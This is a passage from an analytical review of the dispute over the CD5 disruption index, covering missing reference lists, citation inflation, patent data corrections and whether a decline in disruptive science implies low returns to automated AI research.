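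Holst and colleagues added a separate control for having no recorded references. For patents, this reduced the estimated fall in CD5 between 1980 and 2010 from 0.37 to 0.16. For SciSciNet papers, it reduced the fall between 1944 and 2010 from 0.16 to 0.04. With the control, the regression explained 95% of the variation in paper scores, up from 15%. Most of the variation in CD5 in SciSciNet therefore came from whether the database listed any references for a paper.

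### The reply

Park and colleagues accept that the histograms were wrong but reject the critics' conclusion. In their reply, they ran the critics' regression, with its control for missing reference lists, on the original Web of Science papers. The average still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. For patents it fell by 0.155 between 1980 and 2010, which agrees with the critics' estimate. They also point out that the fall remained statistically significant in the critics' regressions, and that the critics relied on how a chart looked instead of discussing this.

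This is a fair criticism of the preprint, which described the decline in papers as "negated" when a fall of 0.04 remained. But with more than 22 million papers, even a trivial trend would be statistically significant, so significance doesn't show that the remaining fall is large enough to matter.

Park and colleagues argue that the decline is large. For papers, they compare the fall of 0.082 with the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and an average Nobel-winning paper, at 0.131. They also calculate that an increase of 0.082 would lift a median paper to the 93rd percentile. For patents, the fall of 0.155 is about the same as the gap between an average patent, at 0.123, and the average of 37 landmark patents, at 0.270.

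These comparisons are less impressive than they sound. Most papers score so close to zero that a small change in score moves a paper past millions of others. One of the matched studies in Leibel and Bornmann's review found almost identical scores for Nobel papers and ordinary papers from the same journals, so the Nobel gap is a poor measure of the importance of research. Nobel papers also tend to be old, so missing reference lists may have raised their average score.

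A further test leaves out papers with no recorded references. Park and colleagues ranked the remaining SciSciNet papers by disruption and found that the average rank fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. For comparison, they measured other long-run changes in science in the same way. The share of women in research teams rose by 13.6 points, the age of cited works by 13.2 and team size by 28.0.

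The result shows that the decline does not depend entirely on zero-reference records. It is weaker evidence about the size of the change, because a rise in score from 0.0001 to 0.0002 changes a paper's rank as much as any other rise past the same number of papers. A linear time trend accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the ranks. The scores in this test also count all later citations instead of only those from the first five years, so older papers had more time to collect citations.

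Park and colleagues therefore tried four other measures, again excluding zero-reference papers. All four declined in both databases. In Web of Science, DI5 fell by 23 percentile points, the variant without N_R by 16, and the chance of a positive score by 7.5. The fourth measure, which uses the age of the works that later papers cite, fell by 36. The declines in SciSciNet were smaller, between about 4 and 22 points. It would be hard to attribute all of these declines to missing reference lists, although longer reference lists could still affect several of the measures.

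#### The quality of the two databases

In their reply, Park and colleagues also criticize the data behind the critique. In SciSciNet, 23.1% of papers have a score of 1, compared with 4.3% in Web of Science. Park and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the critics' choice of documents. They had kept only research articles and left out the humanities, where authors often put references in footnotes that databases miss. Holst and colleagues had included all fields and many editorials, news items and book reviews, which often cite nothing.

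Park and colleagues then looked up the critics' sample of 100 papers in Web of Science. The database contained 48 of them and had recorded the references correctly for 45. Their original analysis had excluded the other three, two because they were not in English and one because it was a review. So most of the errors the critics found by hand in SciSciNet would not have affected the 2023 study.

This weakens the 93% figure as a description of Web of Science, but it does not show that Web of Science's zero-reference records are correct. The critics selected these papers because their references were missing from SciSciNet, and Web of Science may well have different gaps. A direct test would take papers with no recorded references in Web of Science and check the originals for references.

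The reply also makes a larger comparison, using 23.6 million papers that appear in both databases. Of these, 22.6% have no recorded references in SciSciNet and 4.6% have none in Web of Science, so Web of Science is more complete. But of the 1.09 million papers without references in Web of Science, about 280,000 have references in SciSciNet. About a quarter of the empty reference lists in Web of Science are therefore probably errors, and the true share could be higher because a paper's references can be missing from both databases.

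The disagreement about patents is partly about what counts as an error. Park and colleagues reviewed the critics' 100 patents and found only one missing reference that their own rules should have included. The rest were to documents they had deliberately left out, such as foreign patents, patent applications and scientific articles, or to American patents from before 1976, when the machine-readable records begin. They note that these exclusions are standard in patent research. Still, a patent that cites only excluded documents scores 1, as if it had no predecessors, because of the limits of the data.

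#### Should works without references count?

Park and colleagues also object in principle to discarding every work with no recorded references. A radically new invention may have little to cite. Several founding patents of biotechnology, including early ones on monoclonal antibodies and DNA synthesis, cite no earlier patents. Discarding all such works could remove some of the inventions that a study of disruption should find.

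The examples are good ones, but the index does not show that these patents are groundbreaking, since it would give a score of 1 to any patent with no recorded references and one later citation. An investigator who knows the history of biotechnology can separate such patents from records with missing data, but that distinction is lost when a computer averages millions of records. The critics' samples suggest that records with missing data are far more common.

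The same problem affects the finding that the number of highly disruptive works stayed constant. The highest of the four bands runs from 0.75 to 1, so it includes the 972,161 papers that score exactly 1. If many of these scores come from missing references, the constant count in that band is no more reliable than the decline in the average score.

### The random rewiring of citations

Part of the dispute concerns the check with random networks, which Park and colleagues used to test whether changes in the volume of publishing and citing could explain the decline without any change in how researchers use earlier work. They swapped the targets of pairs of citations. If paper A cites B and paper C cites D, a swap makes A cite D and C cite B. They allowed a swap only if it preserved the publication years of the citing and cited works. After a very large number of swaps, each work still had as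 many references and citations as before, but which works cited which was largely random.

They made ten such networks and recalculated CD5 in each. For every work they then computed a z-score:

z = (real CD5 − average CD5 in the rewired networks) / standard deviation in the rewired networks

A negative z-score means a work is less disruptive than chance would predict. The average z-score was negative and fell over time. Park and colleagues concluded that the gap between real and random scores was widening, and that the decline therefore exceeded what the network's changing structure could produce.

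Holst and colleagues plotted the average CD5 of the rewired networks and found that it fell almost exactly as the real average had. A work with no recorded references keeps none after rewiring, so it scores 1 in every random network too. The critics took the matching curves as further proof that works without recorded references drive the decline.

They also found that the gap between the real and random averages had narrowed over time, contrary to the original conclusion. A z-score can fall while the gap narrows if the standard deviation shrinks faster. For example, suppose the real score is 0.10, the random average is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so the z-score is −2. If those numbers later become 0.02, 0.12 and 0.02, the gap has halved from 0.20 to 0.10, but the z-score has fallen to −5.

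Park and colleagues make two main points in reply. Rewiring preserves much more than the number of zero-reference works. It also preserves how many references and citations every other work has, so a matching decline cannot show which of these features caused it. They add a mathematical argument. In a large random network, hardly any later work cites both a paper and one of its references, so N_B is close to 0 and the score becomes approximately

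N_F / (N_F + N_R)

N_R stays roughly the same after rewiring because the references still receive as many citations as before. If papers' references collect more citations over the decades, this expression falls even when everyone cites at random. On this view, the critics should have expected the rewired average to decline even if no reference lists were missing.

The argument is correct, and it undermines the critics' claim that rewiring proves their explanation. But it also implies that average CD5 can fall a long way just because citation volumes change. So whichever side is right about missing references, the raw fall of 90% or more in most fields does not measure how much less disruptive science has become.

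To avoid the problem, Park and colleagues repeated the comparison with the variant that leaves out N_R. The real average declined and the random average stayed flat. The flat random average is less informative than it looks, because the variant must be close to 1 when almost nobody cites both a paper and its references. The decline in the real scores is the important result, and the reply reports that it remains when zero-reference papers are left out.

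A more demanding regression controls for both missing reference lists and each work's score in the rewired networks, and it does not depend on z-scores. With both controls, the fall is 0.044 for papers and 0.068 for patents. These seem to be the exchange's best estimates of the remaining decline, although a linear control may not remove the whole effect of citation volumes.

### What the two sides accept and dispute

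The table lists the main regression estimates from the preprints. All of them also control for field, team size and the usual length of reference lists.

| Works and period | Further controls | Estimated fall in CD5 | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents, 1980–2010 | None | 0.37 | Holst and colleagues |
| Patents, 1980–2010 | Missing reference lists | 0.16 | Both sides |
| Patents, 1980–2010 | Missing reference lists and rewired scores | 0.07 | Park and colleagues |
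| SciSciNet papers, 1944–2010 | None | 0.16 | Holst and colleagues |
| SciSciNet papers, 1944–2010 | Missing reference lists | 0.04 | Holst and colleagues |
| Web of Science papers, 1945–2010 | Missing reference lists | 0.08 | Park and colleagues |
| Web of Science papers, 1945–2010 | Missing reference lists and rewired scores | 0.04 | Park and colleagues |

Controlling for missing reference lists removes more than half of the estimated fall for patents and about three quarters for SciSciNet papers. For Web of Science papers, the remaining fall of 0.08 is roughly a fifth of the raw falls in the social and physical sciences, although the other controls account for some of the reduction.

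On these numbers, both sides overstated their case at first. The 2023 article described a collapse in disruption, but most of it appears to come from flaws in the data. The 2024 preprint presented missing references as the hidden cause of the decline, but a smaller decline clearly remains after correcting for them. The critics softened their title for *Nature* to *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*.

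The public statements accompanying the exchange on 12 August 2026 were less cautious. Vincent Ginis, who led the critics' research, said in a statement from his university, VUB in Brussels, that "almost the entire decline" disappears once the errors are corrected. That fairly describes the results for SciSciNet papers but not for patents. He added that the correction does not show science becoming more groundbreaking. In a statement from INSEAD, the business school where he works, Michael Park called the remaining decline large and again compared it to the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. The same statement refers to more than 100 independent studies with similar findings, but those that use the same index without correcting for missing references could share the same error.

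The two sides agree on several points. Both accept that the histograms left out works with a score of 1 and that the averages included them. Neither disputes that a cited work with no recorded references automatically gets this score. Their estimates for patents with the added control are nearly identical, and both sides' regressions still show a decline.

They disagree about whether works without recorded references belong in the analysis, whether the remaining decline is large enough to matter, and how badly the problem affects Web of Science. The last question is factual, but outsiders cannot easily check it because Park and colleagues were not allowed to share the Web of Science records. According to The Economist, Holst maintains that his group reconstructed how the 2023 study used the database and that the critique still holds, while Russell Funk, one of the original authors, says the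 group did so improperly.

In *Disruption eruption*, a commentary from the Research on Research Institute, Curry and Waltman (2026) take neither side. They write that the exchange in *Nature* has not settled the matter, and note that the critics have since posted a further reply online. They blame reliance on a closed database and a three-year publication process, during which the 2023 article continued to influence policy. Writing in *Meta Morsels 3* in October, Curry (2026) still described the dispute as not fully resolved, but saw signs of a possible compromise in later reporting by the science writer Nicola Jones.

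## Longer reference lists, incomplete patent data and evidence beyond citations

Average disruption scores could fall even if every database were complete. Scientists publish more papers each year than they used to, and papers have longer reference lists. Bibliometricians call this growth citation inflation. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, argue that citation inflation drives the index towards zero however original the research is.

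In Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of papers, the average reference list grew from 9 works in the 1960s to 23 in the 2000s. The total number of citations in Web of Science has grown by about 5% a year, doubling every 13.6 years. About two thirds of that growth comes from more papers and one third from longer reference lists.

### How longer lists lower a score

In the earlier example, 30 later works cite only the paper, 10 cite both and 60 cite only its references, which gives a score of 0.2. If the same paper came out when papers cited more references, 140 works might cite only its references. The score would then fall to (30 − 10)/180, or about 0.11, although the same 40 works cite the paper in the same way.

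The score equals the variant that omits N_R, divided by 1 + N_R/(N_F + N_B). Petersen and colleagues argue that N_R grows faster than N_F + N_B. When researchers publish more papers, both quantities grow and the effect cancels out in the ratio. But a later paper can cite the focal paper only once, while a longer reference list gives it more chances to cite one of the focal paper's predecessors. The ratio should therefore rise roughly in proportion to the length of reference lists, and it does in their data.

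This argument is a little loose, because longer lists also bring the focal paper more citations. The conclusion still holds because the focal paper's own list has grown too. If a paper and each of its references attract equally many citations, with little overlap, then nine references together attract nine times as many citations as the paper, and 23 references attract 23 times as many. If the variant without N_R is 0.5 in both cases, the original index is 0.5/10, or 0.05, with nine references and 0.5/24, or about 0.02, with 23.

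A larger N_R also pulls negative scores towards zero, so Petersen and colleagues describe the index as converging to zero instead of falling. Because N_R cannot change the sign of a score, citation inflation of this kind cannot explain a fall in the share of papers with positive scores. Lin and colleagues recommend using the sign when comparing collections of papers, and *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) recommends it for comparisons over time.

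The decline remains on this test. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Li et al., 2025) reports that the share of papers with a positive score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020.

But longer lists can also change the sign in another way, by raising N_B. Suppose each work citing a paper has a 5% chance of also citing each of the paper's references, independently. With nine references, 63% of the citing works cite none of them, and the paper's score is positive. With 23 references, only 31% cite none of them, and the score is negative. The longer list alone changes the paper's classification from disruptive to consolidating. So even a fall in the share of positive scores may partly reflect longer reference lists.

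It is not obvious that researchers should correct for this. Authors may cite more because online journals have room for longer lists, or because search engines make older papers easier to find. A correction is then appropriate, because the change has little to do with disruption. But authors may also cite more because their work builds on more predecessors, and then a correction would remove part of the decline that researchers are trying to measure. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) calls this a dilemma and does not find a general solution.

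### Simulations and regressions

*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) tests the argument on artificial citation networks. Each network starts with 30 papers, each with five references. Over 150 simulated years, the number of new papers grows by 3.3% a year and the length of reference lists by 1.8%, as in the real data. The simulated papers have no content, so a falling score cannot mean they have become less original. The average CD5 still falls by about as much as Park and colleagues reported.

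In a second set of networks, reference lists stop growing in year 108, at 34 works. The average score then stops falling and begins to rise, while in the first set it keeps approaching zero.

The simulation shows that citation inflation can produce a large decline in measured disruption, but it is weaker evidence that inflation caused the real decline. Much of the reported decline came from records with missing reference lists, and the simulated networks have no such records. A model that reproduces the whole decline without them must exaggerate the effect of inflation, because inflation and missing reference lists cannot each account for nearly all of the same decline.

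Petersen and colleagues also used a natural experiment at the journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. From 2011 authors could choose a longer, online-only format called PNAS Plus, and editors handled both formats the same way. Among 18,644 articles from 2011 to 2015, those in the longer format had an average of 57 references, compared with 41 for the rest. The two groups had similar numbers of authors and citations. Disruption scores in the longer format were slightly closer to zero, and the difference in reference lists accounted for the whole gap. The effect is small. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024), an earlier version of the same article, reports a coefficient that implies a change of about 0.003 when the number of references doubles.

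Their 2023 regression on three million papers from 1990 to 2009 gives a larger effect. With year, team size and citations held constant, a paper with 50 references scores about 0.06 lower than one with five. If the same relationship held in earlier decades, the growth from 9 to 23 references would lower the average score by about 0.02, well below the fall of 0.04 to 0.08 that remained for papers after the control for missing reference lists.

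#### The claimed rise after 2005

The 2025 article includes a regression on 7.8 million articles published between 1995 and 2015. It controls for references, citations and team size, and allows the effect of each to level off. Petersen and colleagues conclude that disruptiveness "incrementally increased from 2005-2015". But by their own calculation, it varied by only 0.00045 over the 21 years on a scale from −1 to 1, or 0.06 standard deviations. They call this the level of noise, so a better summary is that disruption did not change.

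In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, the defenders answer that the study begins after the steepest part of the decline and leaves out papers with fewer than ten references, which may include disruptive ones. Both points are fair. Watson and Crick's paper on DNA cited six works, so the study would exclude a paper like it. But the cut-off also removes most records with missing references. The regression is therefore good evidence that disruption was roughly flat in ordinary research articles from 1995 to 2015, though it does not cover the years from 1945 to 1995.

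#### Does the length of the list matter at all?

Lin and colleagues reply that a paper competes for citations mainly with its most-cited reference, so the number of references doesn't matter. They compared papers that had similar scores on the variant without N_R and whose most-cited references were equally famous relative to the papers themselves. Among these papers, the length of the reference list made no difference to the disruption score.

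This test is weak because it controls for the variables through which a longer reference list would act. A longer list is more likely to include a famous paper, and famous papers collect more citations than they once did. The number of citations needed to be in the top 1% of papers rose from about 55 in 1965 to about 125 in 2005, according to Petersen and colleagues.

Petersen and colleagues wrongly write that the 2023 study by Park and colleagues left the number of references out of its regressions. The study's supplement lists that number among the controls for the main trend. Average CD5 for papers falls by 0.27 between 1945 and 2010 without controls, and by 0.22 with controls for each paper's references. Adding controls for the yearly growth of each field increases the fall to 0.41. An estimate that changes this much is hard to trust. When publishing, citing and team size all grow steadily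 together, a regression cannot easily separate their effects from the passage of time.

The results also depend on how many years of citations researchers count. Petersen and colleagues found that larger teams produce slightly more disruptive papers. Lin and colleagues reproduced this result when they counted citations for five years, but found that larger teams produce less disruptive papers when they counted for ten years or more. They advise against using five years because disruptive papers tend to gain recognition slowly.

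The best evidence that the decline in papers' disruptiveness is more than citation inflation comes from Yu and colleagues (2025), who analysed 114 million papers in Web of Science, OpenAlex and SciSciNet. According to Park and colleagues, Yu's team checked for both citation inflation and zero-reference works and still found a systematic decline.

### Patents with missing predecessors

The evidence on patents is clearer, because researchers can restore most of the missing references. Park and colleagues left out references to patents from before 1976. A patent from 1980 mostly builds on older inventions, so in their data it appears to have few predecessors or none. *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023; revised February 2026) restores these references. The older patents are missing from the machine-readable records, but later patents still cite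 them by number.

One patent in the study, granted in 1980, cites 13 patents from 1958 to 1974, but it cites none in the data that Park and colleagues used.

Macher and colleagues first repeated the original method on 3.66 million patents in all fields of technology. The average CD5 fell from 0.39 in 1980 to 0.05 in 2010. When they included the older references, it fell from 0.09 to 0.05. The missing references therefore account for 0.30 of the 0.34 drop, or 88%.

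They also moved the cut-off. When they ignored references to patents from before 1986, the steep fall came just after 1986, and when they moved the cut-off to 1996, the fall came just after 1996. The timing of a real decline in disruptive invention would not depend on the cut-off. As one would expect, the error was largest for mechanical patents, which cite older inventions, and smallest for information technology.

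The exchange in *Nature* showed that a simple control for patents with no recorded references removed only a little over half of the decline. Macher and colleagues remove much more because they also account for patents that are missing only some of their references. If nine of a patent's ten references date from before 1976, a database that begins in that year still records one. The simple control then treats the patent as complete, although most of the references that could lower its disruption score are missing.

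#### The change in patent law

A second gap affects recent patents. A 1999 American law required the patent office to publish most applications 18 months after filing. Inventors began to cite published applications as well as granted patents, and by 2015 applications made up about a quarter of the citations in American patents. Park and colleagues counted only citations to granted patents, so recent patents also appear to have fewer predecessors than they do, which raises their scores.

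Leaving out applications hides a decline instead of creating one. When Macher and colleagues restore the old references but not the applications, the average follows a U shape and is nearly as high in 2016 as in 1980. When they make both corrections, it falls from 0.09 in 1980 to about 0.04 in 2005 and then stays roughly level until 2016.

Even this small decline may be partly due to citation inflation, which Macher and colleagues do not correct for. Their figures imply that patents from 1980 to 2010 cited an average of about 12 earlier patents, while those from 2011 to 2016 cited about 19, even without counting applications.

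#### More highly disruptive patents

Macher and colleagues also dispute the finding that the number of highly disruptive patents stayed constant. The number of patents scoring above 0.75 under the original method fell by 53% between 1980 and 2010. They suggest the decline was hard to see because the chart also included the far more numerous patents with scores just above zero.

With both corrections, the number more than doubled between 1980 and 2016, with much of the growth after 2008. Mechanical patents were the exception. Of the patents that scored above 0.75 in 1980 on the original method, a quarter have a negative score once the missing references are restored.

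The increase does not mean that a typical patent has become more disruptive. The patent office granted an average of about 118,000 of these patents a year between 1980 and 2010, and about 277,000 a year between 2011 and 2016, so the number of highly disruptive patents could double while their share fell. But if what matters is how many new directions inventors open up, a shrinking share is much less worrying than a shrinking number.

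### Words instead of citations

Analyzing text avoids all these problems, because a missing reference list does not affect the words in a title. Park and colleagues reasoned that disruptive work introduces new words and new combinations of words. For each field and year, they pooled the titles and divided the number of different words by the total. Between 1945 and 2010, this ratio fell by between 76.5% and 88% for papers, depending on the field. For patents, it fell by between 32.5% and 81% from 1980 to 2010. The share of word pairs that had never appeared together in an earlier title in the same field also fell.

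Growth in the number of papers also distorts these measures. Common words repeat, so the ratio of different words to total words falls as a text gets longer. If a field publishes ten times as many papers and their titles contain four times as many different words, the ratio falls by 60%, even if every author writes as before. New word pairs also become rarer as earlier titles accumulate. For word diversity, Park and colleagues got similar results with normalised entropy, which is less sensitive to the amount of text but still affected by it.

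Park and colleagues also compared the most common verbs. In paper titles these included "produce", "report", "determine" and "measure" in 1950, and "improve", "enhance", "associate" and "mediate" in 2010. The researchers see a shift from discovering things to improving or assessing them. The amount of text should affect this comparison less, but the choice of verbs also depends on which fields are growing. "Induce" and "mediate", for example, are standard terms in molecular biology. The change is less striking in patents, where "make", "produce" and "form" are in the top ten in both 1980 and 2010.

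Other researchers have applied text measures to patents, with mixed results. According to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, Bowen and colleagues (2019) found that the average disruptive potential of American patents had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Their measure uses how fast a patent's vocabulary is growing in use. Yang (2025) compared CD5 with a text-based measure of breakthroughs on more than six million patents and found that CD5 fell steadily, while the text measure rose and fell with the economy.

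Macher and colleagues mention two more studies that disagree. Kalyani (2022) counted new two-word phrases in patents and reached a different conclusion from theirs, while Braguinsky and colleagues (2023) found a sharp increase in novel patent applications since 2005. So text measures do not confirm a steady decline in patent novelty, and the result depends heavily on what a researcher counts as new.

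### The inventory of 105 studies

Park and colleagues often cite the number of studies that agree with them. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, from February 2026, lists 105 studies with evidence on trends in disruption, most of which report a decline. Three of its five authors, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, wrote the original article in *Nature*. That overlap is a reason to check how the list was compiled and how independent its entries are, though not a reason to dismiss the paper.

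The review began with 1,587 works that cite at least one of four well-known articles on disruption, plus others added by hand. It covers those with empirical evidence on trends in disruption and leaves out the larger literature on novelty and breakthroughs. It includes even studies that report a trend only in passing, which should reduce the effect of the bias towards publishing striking results.

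At least seven of the 105 entries have Park, Leahey or Funk among their authors, including the 2023 article and the reply to its critics, which use the same data. The list also includes the main critics. Holst and colleagues are listed because their regressions still showed a decline, and Petersen and colleagues because they reproduced the decline before attributing it to citation inflation. The entries are accurate, but a reader who sees only the total could mistake the critics' papers for support.

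Shared data are a bigger problem than shared authors. In the inventory, 20 studies use Microsoft Academic Graph, nine use OpenAlex and seven use SciSciNet. OpenAlex began as the successor to Microsoft Academic Graph, and SciSciNet is built largely on it, so errors in the reference lists of one can easily recur in the others. Many of the patent studies also use American records that begin in 1976. For instance, He and colleagues (2024) report that CD5 fell by between 79% and nearly 100% in different fields from 1980 to 2010. That is close to the original result, probably because their data have the same gap, so the agreement does not test whether the records are complete.

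Some entries in the inventory provide only indirect evidence that disruption has declined. Coles (2024), for example, found that very large teams tend to build on existing ideas and that such teams have become more common. The decline in disruption is the inventory's inference from those two findings.

#### Cars, songs and firms

The most independent evidence does not use citations between papers or patents. Researchers have calculated disruption scores for car models, mobile phones, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints from the similarity of the products, sounds or images, and they report a decline in all four. Missing bibliographic records therefore cannot explain every result.

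But these studies may have the same problem as the patent records at the start of their data. The first mobile phones in a dataset have few or no recorded predecessors, so they are likely to look disruptive. In one study, the most disruptive phones of all four manufacturers belonged to their first product lines. Products may really become less disruptive as a technology matures, but that would not show that innovation in general is slowing, because new technologies keep appearing.

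Several economic studies look at how often new firms displace old ones. Bessen and colleagues (2020) found that leading American firms became more likely to lose their position between 1970 and the late 1990s, and much less likely after about 2000. This doesn't match the citation evidence, in which the disruptiveness of patents fell mostly before 2000 and then levelled off. Market leaders may also keep their position for reasons unrelated to invention, such as weaker competition policy.

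#### The exceptions

The inventory includes fields in which disruption has risen, such as fetal surgery. It argues that an error in the method would produce a decline everywhere, so these exceptions support the general finding. This is only partly convincing, because such an error need not produce the same trend everywhere. The patent data show that the effect of missing references differs between fields, and the growth of reference lists also differs.

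The evidence on AI itself is contradictory. Tang and colleagues (2024) found that AI papers became less disruptive from 1950 to 2014 and then more disruptive as deep learning spread. Cao and Cai (2026) found a decline over two decades in nearly all kinds of AI patents.

### What remains after each correction

The corrections address different errors and cover different periods, so their effects cannot simply be added together. The table shows how much of the decline remains after each correction.

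| Correction | What remains | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Papers: control for missing reference lists, 1940s to 2010 | A fall of 0.04 to 0.08 | Holst and colleagues; Park and colleagues |
| Papers: use only the sign of the score, 1965–2020 | A fall in positive scores from nearly 50% to under 20% | Li and colleagues, in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* |
| Papers: control for references, citations and team size, 1995–2015 | No meaningful change | Petersen and colleagues |
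| Patents: control for missing reference lists, 1980–2010 | A fall of 0.16 | Holst and colleagues; Park and colleagues |
| Patents: restore references to patents from before 1976, 1980–2010 | A fall of 0.04 | Macher and colleagues |
| Patents: also count citations to applications, 1980–2016 | A fall of about 0.05 by 2005, then roughly level | Macher and colleagues |

The reported steep decline in the disruptiveness of patents was an error. There was only a small decline, before 2005, which growing reference lists might explain. The number of highly disruptive patents has increased.

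Disruption in papers probably did decline moderately, mostly before the 1990s. The decline remains when zero-reference records are removed, and it also appears in the sign of the score, which a growing denominator cannot change. It is uncertain how much of the decline would remain after a full correction for longer reference lists. The regression with the most careful correction finds no decline, but it starts in 1995, when most of the fall was already over.

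## Whether a fall in disruption can be turned into a returns parameter

Suppose papers and patents really have become much less disruptive. The argument for low returns is then that the world employs many times more researchers than in 1945 but they produce about as many breakthroughs a year, so each breakthrough takes more and more research effort. AI systems that take over the research would also need more and more effort for each breakthrough, so automation would not make progress accelerate for long.

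The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor give a careful version of the first half of this argument in *Could AI slow science?*, a July 2025 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They write that progress has been constant or slowing "by any available measure", even though the number of scientific papers doubles every 12 years and research spending by the seven largest funding countries quadrupled between 2000 and 2021. Their evidence includes Park and colleagues' finding that the number of highly disruptive works stayed constant, and a survey by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen in which scientists rated Nobel-winning discoveries from earlier and later decades as about equally important.

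Narayanan and Kapoor draw no conclusion about r. They consider it very clear that progress has slowed relative to the resources going in, but less clear what has happened to progress overall. They doubt that science is running out of easy discoveries, because better tools and new fields such as genetics keep supplying more. They suspect the slowdown comes from scientists publishing too much. Researchers can read only so many papers, so unusual ideas get lost and attention goes to work that is already famous. In Jones's equation, this crowding looks more like a low λ than a high β.

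Curmedgeon's Corner, a pseudonymous author in *Aporia* magazine, goes further, citing Park and colleagues in an essay that dismisses both Ray Kurzweil's forecast of ever faster progress and the idea of an intelligence explosion. The essay attributes the decline to a shortage of "low hanging fruit", an explanation that Park and colleagues doubted. In an older essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet similarly argued that the number of papers and the computing power available to science had grown exponentially, while the real impact of science had not kept up.

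*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. It compares yearly R&D spending, which rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains in points shrink as models approach that limit, even if each improvement removes the same share of the remaining errors. A model that improves from 68% to 84% gains 16 points and one that improves from 84% to 92% gains 8, although both halve the number of wrong answers. The paper also assumes that in an intelligence explosion each improvement would take less effort than the last, but r can be above 1 without this.

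Google DeepMind (2024) draws the opposite conclusion from related evidence. Scientists have to master a growing body of knowledge, and the small teams that are often best placed to produce disruptive ideas are becoming rarer. Google DeepMind treats this as a bottleneck that AI could relieve. So people who agree that disruption has declined can still make opposite forecasts if they disagree about the cause.

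### One disruption trend, three values of r

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, models r, the growth of technology relative to the growth of research effort. It uses a measure of R&D inputs and a measure of efficiency or ideas, neither of which the disruption index contains.

In an example with invented numbers, researchers in one field produce 100 highly disruptive works every year, while research effort grows by 4% a year. For simplicity, all progress comes from these works. The technology starts at a level of 100, and the three cases differ only in how much each work improves it.

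| | Small gains | Large gains | Fixed absolute gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly disruptive works per year | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Yearly growth in research effort | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Gain from each work | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.05 units |
| Yearly growth in technology | 1% | 8% | 5% at first, 2.5% after 20 years, 1.25% after 60 years |
| Growth in technology divided by growth in effort | 0.25 | 2 | 1.25 at first, 0.63 after 20 years, 0.31 after 60 years |

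The citation records could be identical in all three cases. With small gains, r is 0.25 and progress from automated research would slow down, whereas with large gains r is 2 and there would be an intelligence explosion. With fixed absolute gains, the ratio starts above 1 and tends to zero, because 5 units a year are a shrinking percentage of a growing total. No constant λ and β fit this last case, because β would have to keep rising.

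The threshold in this example is a gain of 0.04% per work, which would make r exactly 1. Anyone who predicts a fizzle from the constant number of breakthroughs has to show that a typical breakthrough yields a smaller gain than that.

The argument does show that β is above 0, provided each breakthrough raises technology by the same percentage as before. A constant number of breakthroughs then produces constant growth, even though research effort is growing. A β above 0 does not by itself rule out an explosion.

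An actual fall in the number of breakthroughs wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose the number dropped by a fifth while the size of each breakthrough stayed the same. Technology that used to grow by 10% a year would now grow by 8%. With effort growing by 4%, the ratio of the two growth rates would still be 2, down from 2.5. A falling growth rate shows that the field has not reached steady growth, so the true r could be lower than 2, by an amount that depends on where the growth rate settles.

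### What the index leaves out

Anyone making this argument has to measure research effort with other data, and the result depends on which data they choose. A number of papers that doubles every 12 years grows by about 6% a year, while spending that quadruples in 21 years grows by about 7%. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the number of people who have written a paper has grown even faster than the number of papers. Spending also has to be divided by researchers' wages to give a measure of effort.

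The level of technology is a harder problem. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024), which calculates disruption scores for AI papers, defines disruption as "making previous state-of-the-art obsolete". A method can do this whether it is 1% better than its predecessor or a hundred times better, and later authors might cite it in exactly the same way in either case.

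Using comparisons between countries to estimate a conversion rate between disruption scores and technology could give badly wrong results, as Rutzer, Filimonovic and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries*. In the usual American patent data, inventors in the United States appear less disruptive than those in Japan, South Korea, China and every major European country, although other evidence points to American technological leadership. Much of the gap exists because American records omit citations made at foreign patent offices, which matter most for foreign inventions. When Rutzer and colleagues add these citations, the United States moves ahead of the European countries and the Asian lead shrinks substantially. A conversion rate estimated from the uncorrected comparison between the United States and Europe would therefore have had the wrong sign.

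The index also doesn't measure how large each breakthrough is. A patent that hardly anyone cites can still score highly, so Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues (2026), in *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?*, propose a measure that combines disruptiveness with impact and novelty. They calibrate it on patents by members of the American National Inventors Hall of Fame. They find that a patent's weakest dimension determines whether it counts as paradigm-shifting, so high disruptiveness cannot make up for low impact. This measure is better at identifying important inventions, but it only ranks patents and doesn't measure by what percentage an invention improved the technology.

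The Nobel survey comes closer to measuring size, since it asked scientists how important discoveries were. If the answers are right, the best discoveries have not become less important. But nobody knows how to translate "equally important" into a percentage gain, or whether it means an equal percentage gain or an equal absolute one. In the example, that choice determines whether r stays constant or tends to zero.

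### Averages, totals and refinements

The best-known disruption figures are averages per paper, which are even less useful for estimating r than the number of breakthroughs. If each researcher in the example publishes at a constant rate, the number of papers also grows by 4% a year, or almost thirteenfold over the 65 years from 1945 to 2010. If all papers except the breakthroughs score 0, the average score falls by 92%, whether r is 0.25 or 2. At best, the fall is an indirect estimate of the growth in research effort, which is easier to measure by counting researchers.

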